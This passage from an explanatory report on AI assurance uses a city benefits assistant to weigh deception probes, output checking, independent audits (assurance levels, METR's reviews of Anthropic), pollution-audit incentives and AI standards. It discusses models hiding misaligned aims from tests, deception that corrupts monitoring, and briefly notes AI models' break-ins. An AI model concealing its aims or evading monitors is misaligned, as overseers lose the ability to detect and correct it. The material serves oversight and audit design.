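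Suppose five of the benefits assistant's 50,000 daily conversations were deceptive, and the probe worked as well there as in the experiment. It would probably flag all five, along with about 500 honest ones. The auditor could then find the five by reading about 505 conversations instead of 50,000. But the probe couldn't show her that there was no deception, because it would still flag about 500 conversations on a day without any. She would also need access to the model's activations, which a company using a closed model can't give her.

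Internal evidence, like behavioural evidence, is better at showing that a model is misaligned than at showing that it isn't. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind quoted in Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026), is optimistic about using interpretability methods to demonstrate misalignment but thinks that failing to find any "tells us little". So even a verifier with access to the model's weights may not be able to establish that it has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability methods are not yet sufficient on their own.

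In one proposed pilot, a verifier working inside a trusted execution environment would reproduce three results about a model: a probe with an AUC of at least 0.95, an experiment that alters part of the model's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. Its proposers think the first two are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but not for the largest models. Their example of a claim to verify is that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The pilot excludes claims that cannot be settled with a set of test cases, so as described it would not test for hidden objectives in general.

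The laboratories have lowered their ambitions too. Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted from complete reverse-engineering to more immediate problems in 2025 (Smith, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*), and Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the need for interpretability is becoming more urgent because models are doing more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic already runs monitors based on internal activity, but in December 2026 the team judged that such tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general, and warns that some of the most useful techniques could get worse as AI develops.

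### Checking the output instead

For some tasks, a buyer can check each output instead of assessing the model. Mathematics is the clearest case. In a language such as Lean, the steps of a proof are so explicit that a small program can confirm that each one follows from the last. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science and supplied proofs of this kind. Anyone can download and check them in minutes (Taylor, 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). The reader doesn't need to know which model wrote the proofs, what it was trained on or whether it has hidden objectives, because none of these affects whether a proof is correct.

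The same approach works for some software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had overlooked for years. This kind of work used to take experts years. The proofs apply to the compiled code, the instructions that the machine runs, so they also cover mistakes introduced by the compiler.

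A checked proof covers only the properties its author stated. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is writing the specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but their argument doesn't depend on their authority. A program can be proven never to crash and still send residents' data to a stranger if the specification doesn't forbid it.

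Checking outputs therefore suits tasks where someone can say precisely what a correct answer is, and where testing an answer is much easier than finding one. The check also has to happen before the output takes effect. Taylor thinks engineering, biotechnology and defence lag behind mathematics in this respect. The benefits assistant does some tasks that suit this kind of checking and some that don't.

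| Output | How to check each one | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The amount of housing support due | An ordinary program applies the rules to the same details | A wrong rule in the program, or a wrong income on the form |
| A quotation from the regulations | A program looks for the exact words in the official text | Whether the passage applies to this resident |
| A form ready to submit | The city's server compares its hash with the one the resident approved | Whether the resident understood it |
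| Advice on which benefit to claim | No mechanical check; a person has to judge it | Whatever that person overlooks |

The first three checks can cover all 50,000 conversations a day, and they keep working if the company replaces the model. For amounts, the city could let the program supply the figure, so that the assistant only has to explain it. No program can check whether the assistant has told a resident with a part-time job and a sick parent about everything she could claim, so for advice the city still depends on the two advisers to mark a sample of answers.

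## How independent audits work and when they can be relied on

The city now has a contract, several sets of records and a plan for marking the assistant's answers. In an audit, someone outside the company examines such evidence, including evidence the public can't see, and reports a conclusion that other people can use. Residents won't read the logs, so they depend on the auditor's competence and on her freedom to report bad news.

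### The steps of an audit

The auditor first sets the scope of the audit, which is what she will examine. Suppose she tests version 3.2 in the chat window and finds it sound, while the company runs the same model on a telephone line with weaker filters. Her finding is correct, but it misleads anyone who applies it to the whole service. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens. A company may show the auditor its best-behaved system. It may change a filter or add a tool after she leaves. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A company may also guard its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors of the leading AI developers to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions. A city that buys one service can manage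 with a narrower scope if the report states it.

The next step is to agree on criteria, which the benefits company and the city have already done in the decision rules attached to the four claims. Audits of AI developers are often weaker at this step because the auditor checks the developer against a policy the developer wrote. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to judge a company against regulations and industry practice as well as its own promises.

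An auditor's access should match the claims being audited. An auditor checking the claim about forms, for example, doesn't need the model's weights. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as accountants do when a client withholds evidence. Otherwise, a company could improve its result by hiding its worst records.

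During testing, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, runs others that the company hasn't seen, and confirms that the version she tested is the one in use. The company shouldn't be able to watch, because it could then train the model on her questions.

The company normally sees the findings in draft to correct mistakes of fact. This is fair, but it also lets the company argue for softer wording, so the final report should state what changed after its comments. The public may get a shortened version while the board or a regulator gets the full one. Even the short version has to include the scope, reasoning and level of confidence, or readers can't tell what the conclusion covers.

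Follow-up shows whether the company fixed the problems. In May 2026 METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, published a review of a February report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It later updated its review and published both versions with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how its judgement changed.

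An audit needs an expiry date or, better, a list of the conditions under which it stays valid. Brundage and colleagues suggest naming the model version, the safety settings and the way customers access the service, and suspending the audit's conclusion when any of them changes materially. There is no agreed threshold yet for a material change. They also suggest checking each part of a company as often as it changes. An auditor could review the company's decision-making once or twice a year, examine each new release, and use software to monitor the live service continuously.

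### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. They designed the levels for developers of frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

| Level and confidence | Duration | Access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
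|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with filters on or off; a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Anything the company conceals |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; computing records; interviews across the company | Negligence; hand-picked test results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
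| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything about every model; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large hidden training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same for several independently chosen teams, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

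At the first level, the auditor accepts most of what the company tells her without checking it. At the second, she uses the company's documents as a guide but bases her conclusions mainly on evidence she has gathered herself. The third level would still not satisfy someone who expects the company to cheat whenever it can. The fourth is meant for that reader, who might be a rival government checking compliance with a treaty.

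Brundage and colleagues think every frontier developer should have at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the leading companies should soon move up to AAL-2. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be practical by mid-year. They judged the top two levels not yet feasible, but thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the demand for audits. Their table is still useful to a sceptic because it lists what each level fails to catch.

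They very roughly estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels. Few cities would spend that on a benefits assistant. If 20 cities used the same assistant and shared an AAL-1 audit, each would pay $15,000 to $30,000 but would still have to check its own filters, documents and approval records.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

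Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. One of the section's eight claims is that severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the training these models received, and tests of their conduct. It describes each argument as making such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion depends on combining them, which works only if they are reasonably independent. If a model could hide its aims from tests, the reassuring results for earlier models and for the current ones might both be wrong for the same reason.

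METR's October review of one section of Anthropic's Risk Report was "relatively lightweight" and used only the report's internal version, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any passage from it, but it removed nothing. In response to Anthropic's comments, METR adjusted some wording and improved part of its methodology, but changed none of its conclusions.

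The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A customer who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss that the main reason for the agreement stops applying as models improve. Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude Mythos 5.2, less than three weeks after the review.

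Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version of its report. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring and couldn't have known it. Through the review, the public learned that the withheld examples made the monitoring look weaker, without seeing the examples themselves. This is the main advantage of a confidential audit over disclosure.

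The October review was modest by the standard of the four levels, because the reviewers worked from a single document and even AAL-1 normally includes testing the system. Brundage and colleagues did count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR meanwhile had much deeper access for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

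| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the risk from misalignment low? | How much faster is Anthropic improving its models? |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal report | Internal data and about fifteen staff interviews |
| Effort | "Relatively lightweight" | The equivalent of two and a half full-time people for over eleven weeks |
| Anthropic's control over publication | It could veto the review or remove any part | It could remove non-public information |
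| What it removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Conclusion | Probably yes, mainly because abilities were limited | About twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

The deeper audit required the public to take more on trust, because METR saw Anthropic's intermediate measurements and forecasts but couldn't publish them. Anthropic thought they might help competitors. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, though they can check a little of the reasoning. On an index of benchmark scores, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The public figures alone are therefore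 much stronger evidence that improvement sped up than that its pace doubled.

Private evidence mattered here too. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that it might plausibly have passed that figure. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. Both versions can be literally true, but they leave readers with different impressions. The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a threshold for faster AI research as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might plausibly have crossed that threshold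 already.

Partway through the audit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so that split remains unverified.

### Conflicts of interest

METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it did accept free use of Anthropic's models. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An auditor can depend on a company without being paid by it, because the company can withdraw access that it gave voluntarily.

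In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The points about ties and authority are sound, and disclosing the ties doesn't remove them. But METR has twice published conclusions that Anthropic had reason to dislike, which is some evidence that it can act as at least a partial check.

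Anthropic announced new terms for METR on 15 October, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Six METR staff get nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team, along with company computers and desks, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. This gives METR more freedom to publish, but working beside the people it assesses may deepen the social ties that Gyges objects to.

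Other professions have rules for such conflicts, and Brundage and colleagues would apply many of them to AI:

- Auditors disclose every financial tie to the company, and lead auditors own none of its shares.
- Firms that audit a company don't also advise it.
- People wait for a set period before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits.
- No single client provides too much of a firm's income.

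Accountants commonly limit the fees from any one client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual total. An AI audit firm might have trouble staying below that limit because there are so few frontier developers. A rule against auditors owning shares in the companies they audit is also hard to apply, because many of the people who understand these systems best own shares in the companies that built them. Brundage and colleagues would let these people join an audit as specialists with a narrow task, provided they disclose the shares and don't lead the audit.

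None of these rules changes who picks the auditor. If the company does, a strict auditor risks losing the next contract.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains. As safeguards, auditors needed a licence, which the regulator could withdraw for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running. Yet the going price of an audit was often below the cost of taking the measurements, which implies that some auditors never took them.

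Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories over two years. They chose about half of the factories at random and changed four things for them:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
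2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit. Factories outside the scheme reported paying about 24,000.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors who came closest to the engineers' readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

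Near the end, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of the other factories to compare the auditors' reports with the true pollution. Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely put a factory within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted no attention. For particulates (fine particles in smoke), auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit, but 59% did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

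Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new arrangements at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The result held when the researchers compared each firm only with itself, so the same auditors reported more truthfully when their incentives changed. The factories also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest sites. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, so they had the most to fear from accurate reports.

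Every factory in the scheme got all four changes, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes work together. A higher fee alone might raise the auditor's income without improving the audits, and with surprise checks alone, auditors hoping to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. They also caution that the result may not apply to other industries.

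The Gujarat example probably carries over to AI best for findings that a second team can measure again, such as a rate of serious errors or the number of forms without an approval. A second team can't re-measure a judgement that a developer has a healthy safety culture. The Gujarat regulator could also shut a factory down, and few recipients of an AI audit have comparable power over the provider.

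The city can copy most of the scheme for its benefits assistant. It can pick the auditor itself, pay a fixed fee from its own budget and have a second pair of advisers re-mark 200 of the 1,000 sampled answers. If each adviser spends five minutes per answer, this takes about 33 hours of adviser time in total. The city could also link part of the fee to how closely the two sets of marks agree, as long as neither pair sees the other's marks before giving its own.

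### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must have had an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

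The law covers only tools that largely replace or heavily influence human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether a tool qualifies. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. They could not tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law, which makes those employers' compliance undecidable in the terms used for auditable claims. An employer without a report may have no tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition.

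In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found that the city's enforcement of the law was weak as well. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had also relied mainly on complaints, but rejected candidates seldom know that software was involved.

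An audit law needs a way to establish which employers it covers, such as a public register in which every employer states whether it uses a tool the law covers. A false entry would then be a specific claim that an inspector could contradict.

### What developers have agreed or have to do

The most prominent commitment to outside audits of AI developers is an accord that the White House released on 29 September 2026. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed on dates.

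| Date | What each company has agreed to do by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor; set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models; announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for the controls in place; try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Oddly, each company is to hire its auditor a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor might test it against, and the company writes those standards itself. A company could meet every deadline without an outsider having tested any of its controls.

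Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define independence, set out who is qualified or explain how to handle conflicts. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one might use a firm that helped design the controls being audited. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does have this gap. Without waiting for the government, the companies could close most of it by publishing the auditor's name, terms of engagement, fee and other business with them. The harder problem is that the accord lets the companies choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's old system did.

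Europe's rules are more specific about when an outsider has to be involved. Developers of the most capable models that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each such model, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside tests if it shows that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it looks for suitable evaluators early and can't find any. The second exception allows for the shortage of evaluators, but a developer might also find none because it offers poor terms. Signing the code is voluntary, although it is a recognised way to show compliance with binding duties under the AI Act.

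Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with the auditors themselves. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers with a certificate get a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. That defence would make a certificate valuable, but it would also give developers more reason to look for a lenient certifier unless someone checked the certifiers' work. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct by them.

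A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that the draft would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic promised to revise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, the bill it was a variation on. He wasn't sure that it was better than passing nothing, because of how much state law it would have displaced.

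### Too few auditors, leaks and false reassurance

Requiring audits can create more work than the available auditors can do. METR's November assessment took about 27 person-weeks and covered one question at one company. Assessing five questions in the same depth at each of the accord's six signatories would take 30 times as much work, or about 16 person-years. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists in areas such as biology or network security, so that no firm needs every skill. They also want a body that can grant and withdraw auditors' accreditation, like the one that has overseen American company auditors since 2002. In the meantime, buyers can reserve scarce experts for questions of judgement and use ordinary accountants for tasks such as comparing a list of forms with a list of approvals.

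Developers worry about leaks. An auditor with deep access could lose or sell the model's weights, and one who works for several companies might carry ideas between them. Companies considering a merger have the same problem, so they give sensitive files to a "clean team" that takes no part in commercial decisions. AI developers can similarly have auditors work on site, on monitored company computers. Secure hardware can also run a test without either side seeing the other's secrets. The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though as of January 2026 only on small systems outside commercial use. These measures reduce the risk of leaks but don't remove it, and each extra auditor adds to it. That is a reason to limit each auditor's access to what is needed to check the developer's claims, but it only weakly supports refusing audits altogether.

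The most serious objection is that a bad audit may be worse than none. Someone living near a Gujarat factory who read its audit report had reason to think the air was cleaner than it was. AI audits can mislead in the same way even when the auditor is honest, because "no evidence of danger" after three weeks of testing sounds much like "safe". Disclosing an audit's limits helps. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, specifies the four-week period it applies to and states whether the companies removed anything important to its conclusions. But few readers will reach these notes, and a company can quote the favourable sentence without them.

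Preparing for an audit can also reveal problems before the auditor finds anything, which is useful whether or not the public believes the auditor's verdict. Anthropic found the fourth break-in by its models while assembling transcripts for METR.

How much the city should rely on an audit depends on what would happen if the audit were wrong. If the company picked and paid the auditor, a favourable report is weak evidence, and the city should repeat a sample of the tests before residents depend on the result. An unfavourable report from the same auditor is stronger evidence, because she had a strong incentive not to write it. If the city chose the auditor, a second team confirmed a sample of her work and the service hasn't changed since, the city can reasonably act on a favourable report. In either case, the city shouldn't rely on the report for claims the auditor didn't examine, such as whether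 the underlying model has hidden aims.

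## How checks become standards, certificates and buying rules

The city's auditor designed her tests for one assistant and one contract. A neighbouring city that wants a similar assistant would have to design its own tests, and nobody could compare the two sets of results. A standard solves this by giving everyone the same procedure or list of requirements.

### From a test to a norm

Suppose the auditor wants other cities to adopt her accuracy test, in which two benefits advisers mark 1,000 sampled answers. She has to describe the test precisely enough that a stranger running it would get nearly the same result. This means specifying what counts as a serious error, how to draw the sample and what happens when the advisers disagree.

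She then takes the draft to a standards body. ISO and IEC write international standards, while CEN and CENELEC write European ones. Committees of experts from companies, governments and other groups revise the draft, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it. They aim for consensus, which means that no important group still strongly objects, even if not everyone agrees.

Once a standard is finished, a certifier checks companies or products against it for a fee and issues a certificate. An accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent. This system takes time to set up. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their standard for managing AI, in December 2023. The American accreditation body ANAB first accredited a certifier for it in September 2024, according to Sensiba, a firm that audits companies against the standard.

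A standard is voluntary until a law or contract refers to it. EU law gives unusual force to harmonised standards, which a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a product which follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who would have to show that the product does not comply.

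### A well-run company with a faulty product

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, but it sets no maximum error rate for any product. A company must have a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside certifier examines the company's documents, interviews staff and normally returns every year, with a full reassessment every three years.

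Suppose the benefits company holds this certificate. It aims for fewer than 3% serious errors, measures the rate every month and makes a manager responsible for it. Residents get bad advice all spring, and in May the rate is 5%. The company records the failure, investigates it and schedules a new version for September. When the certifier visits in June, it finds that the company did everything its procedures require, so the company keeps its certificate. In July the city's auditor finds 52 serious errors in her sample of 1,000, which contradicts the company's accuracy claim. Both findings are correct, because the certifier checked only whether the company followed its procedures.

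Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, but that August its tests missed a routing error that affected Claude Sonnet 4. This doesn't show that Anthropic broke the standard, because a well-managed company can still make mistakes.

The certificate has some value to the city, because a company that measures its errors and has someone in charge of them is more likely to fix them. But a small company without a certificate could have the more accurate assistant, and the city would have to test both to find out.

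### The European standards and the postponed dates

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems. The request covers ten areas, including logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then the extended deadline in August 2025.

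In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work on standards. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in its public consultation could skip the final vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would then deal with comments from the consultation in the next version. So if a national body spots a weak test during the consultation, companies may rely on that test until a second edition appears. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary.

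The first standard from this work is EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its listing in the Official Journal to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". The standard covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, so it mainly concerns the company, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. The Commission asked for a separate standard because ISO/IEC 42001 has different goals and definitions from the quality system the AI Act requires.

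As of October 2026, the other standards were still in development. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for consultation in May, and a draft on logging was available by July. A company can therefore rely on the presumption for its quality system, but not yet for its product's accuracy or robustness.

The delay moved the law's own dates. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, partly because the standards were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

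- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI inside products that already have EU safety rules

A system that decides who may receive a public benefit would fall under the earlier date, while an assistant that only gives advice might not count as high-risk.

For most stand-alone high-risk systems outside biometrics, the AI Act lets the provider assess its own compliance before sale and again after a substantial change. No outside assessor has to approve the system first, though regulators can investigate later. There are no harmonised standards for general-purpose models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any, and it points developers to its code of practice instead.

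Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about whether the Commission makes the standards bodies work openly and include a broad range of people (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The case record with the European Commission's reply (2026) shows that the Ombudsman found no maladministration in November 2026, but she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Readers also have to buy many of the standards texts, including the draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which is sold as a PDF.

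### The two NIST drafts

NIST is trying to speed up the drafting of standards by writing a "zero draft", as complete as it can make it, and submitting it to the private-sector committee that represents the United States in the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. After that, NIST is one of many participants. The first such draft on AI documentation is NIST AI 300-1, which contains the templates for describing datasets and models. The comment period closed in September 2026.

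Companies do not have to follow the draft, even though it uses the word "shall". Amironesei and Dunietz explain that the word only sets out what a company must do before it can truthfully claim to conform. A company that leaves a required field empty, for example, cannot truthfully make that claim. This makes "our documentation conforms to NIST AI 300-1" a fairly checkable claim, although comparing the document with the template shows only whether the fields are there, not whether the entries are true.

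The templates have no place for a filter on the model's output or for an approval step, because Amironesei and Dunietz found no principled way to include some of the parts around a model while leaving out others. The benefits company could therefore weaken its filters without changing its documentation. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, had asked for clearer guidance on whole systems when NIST circulated an outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

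NIST AI 200-2, the TEVV-Athlon draft, describes a four-stage method for building a test. An organisation decides what it wants to know, then assembles a set of "events", as in an athletics contest, to measure it. The city might use one event with ordinary questions, another with people who try to extract a neighbour's details, and a third with advisers working alongside the assistant. The organisation that runs the test decides how often to repeat it. According to Zhao, the draft warns that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets", which is a good reason to build a test around the job.

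ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts tailored tests with one-size-fits-all ones. Results from tailored tests are harder to compare. Comments on NIST's draft framework closed on 6 October. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has separately drafted guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, intended partly to inform buyers.

### Singapore's AI Verify

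Singapore's government introduced AI Verify in 2022 and released its software as open source the following year. AI Verify combines technical tests of the model with a checklist of the company's processes, organised around 11 principles.

The company loads its model and a set of test cases with known correct answers, and the software runs three kinds of test. To test fairness, it compares error rates between groups. If a program that sorts benefit claims wrongly rejects 4% of eligible people under 60 and 9% of those over 60, the report shows that gap. To test robustness, the software alters the inputs slightly and measures how much accuracy falls. To test explainability, it estimates which inputs most affect the result, such as income or age.

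AI Verify sets no pass mark and doesn't certify that a system is safe or free of bias. Companies usually run it on their own machines, as often as they like. This keeps the model and data private, but readers have to trust the company's report unless an outsider repeats the test. In a 2025 pilot, Singapore paired companies with specialist outside testers, which helps with that problem.

These tests suit programs that sort cases or predict numbers. For language models, Singapore has a separate toolkit called Moonshot, which runs sets of benchmark questions and hostile prompts. A buyer should ask which toolkit produced a report, because a fairness score for a program that sorts cases is weak evidence about a chatbot's advice.

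### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, developed by AIUC, an American company that also works on insuring them. It comes closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to measuring what a product does. Certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, according to Fieldguide (2026), an audit-software company whose own agents are certified. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a reseller's listing, the standard has 51 requirements in areas such as privacy, security and reliability. Auditors review a company's working practices once a year, and the technical tests are run at least quarterly.

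Desai reports that AIUC has joined with AICPA, the American accountants' association, to pair this certificate with a SOC 2 examination. In this examination, an accountant reports on a service company's controls, such as limits on who can open customer files. The common "Type 2" version covers how those controls worked over several months. AIUC-1 adds tests of what an AI agent does, which SOC 2 was not designed to cover.

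The combination still leaves a buyer with questions. The seller decides which of its agents to certify and chooses the auditor. AIUC does the technical testing and also accredits the auditors, whereas certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 can be accredited by a body that did not write the standard. If an agent changes every week, a quarterly test covers about one version in 13. Hostile test scenarios based on past incidents are also unlikely to show whether the benefits assistant knows this year's housing limits.

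Companies are adopting it anyway. KPMG announced that one of its own AI systems had received a certificate, and listed Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders.

| Scheme | What it measures | Who checks | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | A certifier the company hires | Yearly, with a full reassessment every three years |
| EN 18286 | A provider's quality system under the AI Act | Usually the provider; regulators can investigate | Before sale and after substantial changes |
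| NIST AI 300-1 (draft) | Whether documentation fits a template | Anyone with the document | No set interval |
| NIST AI 200-2 (draft) | Whatever the organisation chooses to test | The organisation or a tester it hires | No set interval |
| AI Verify | Fairness, robustness and explainability, plus a process checklist | Usually the company | No set interval |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Whether a service company's controls worked | An accountant the company hires | Usually yearly |
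| AIUC-1 | An agent's behaviour in hostile scenarios, plus company practices | AIUC and an auditor the company chooses | Tests quarterly, practices yearly |

### When a seal attracts the wrong companies

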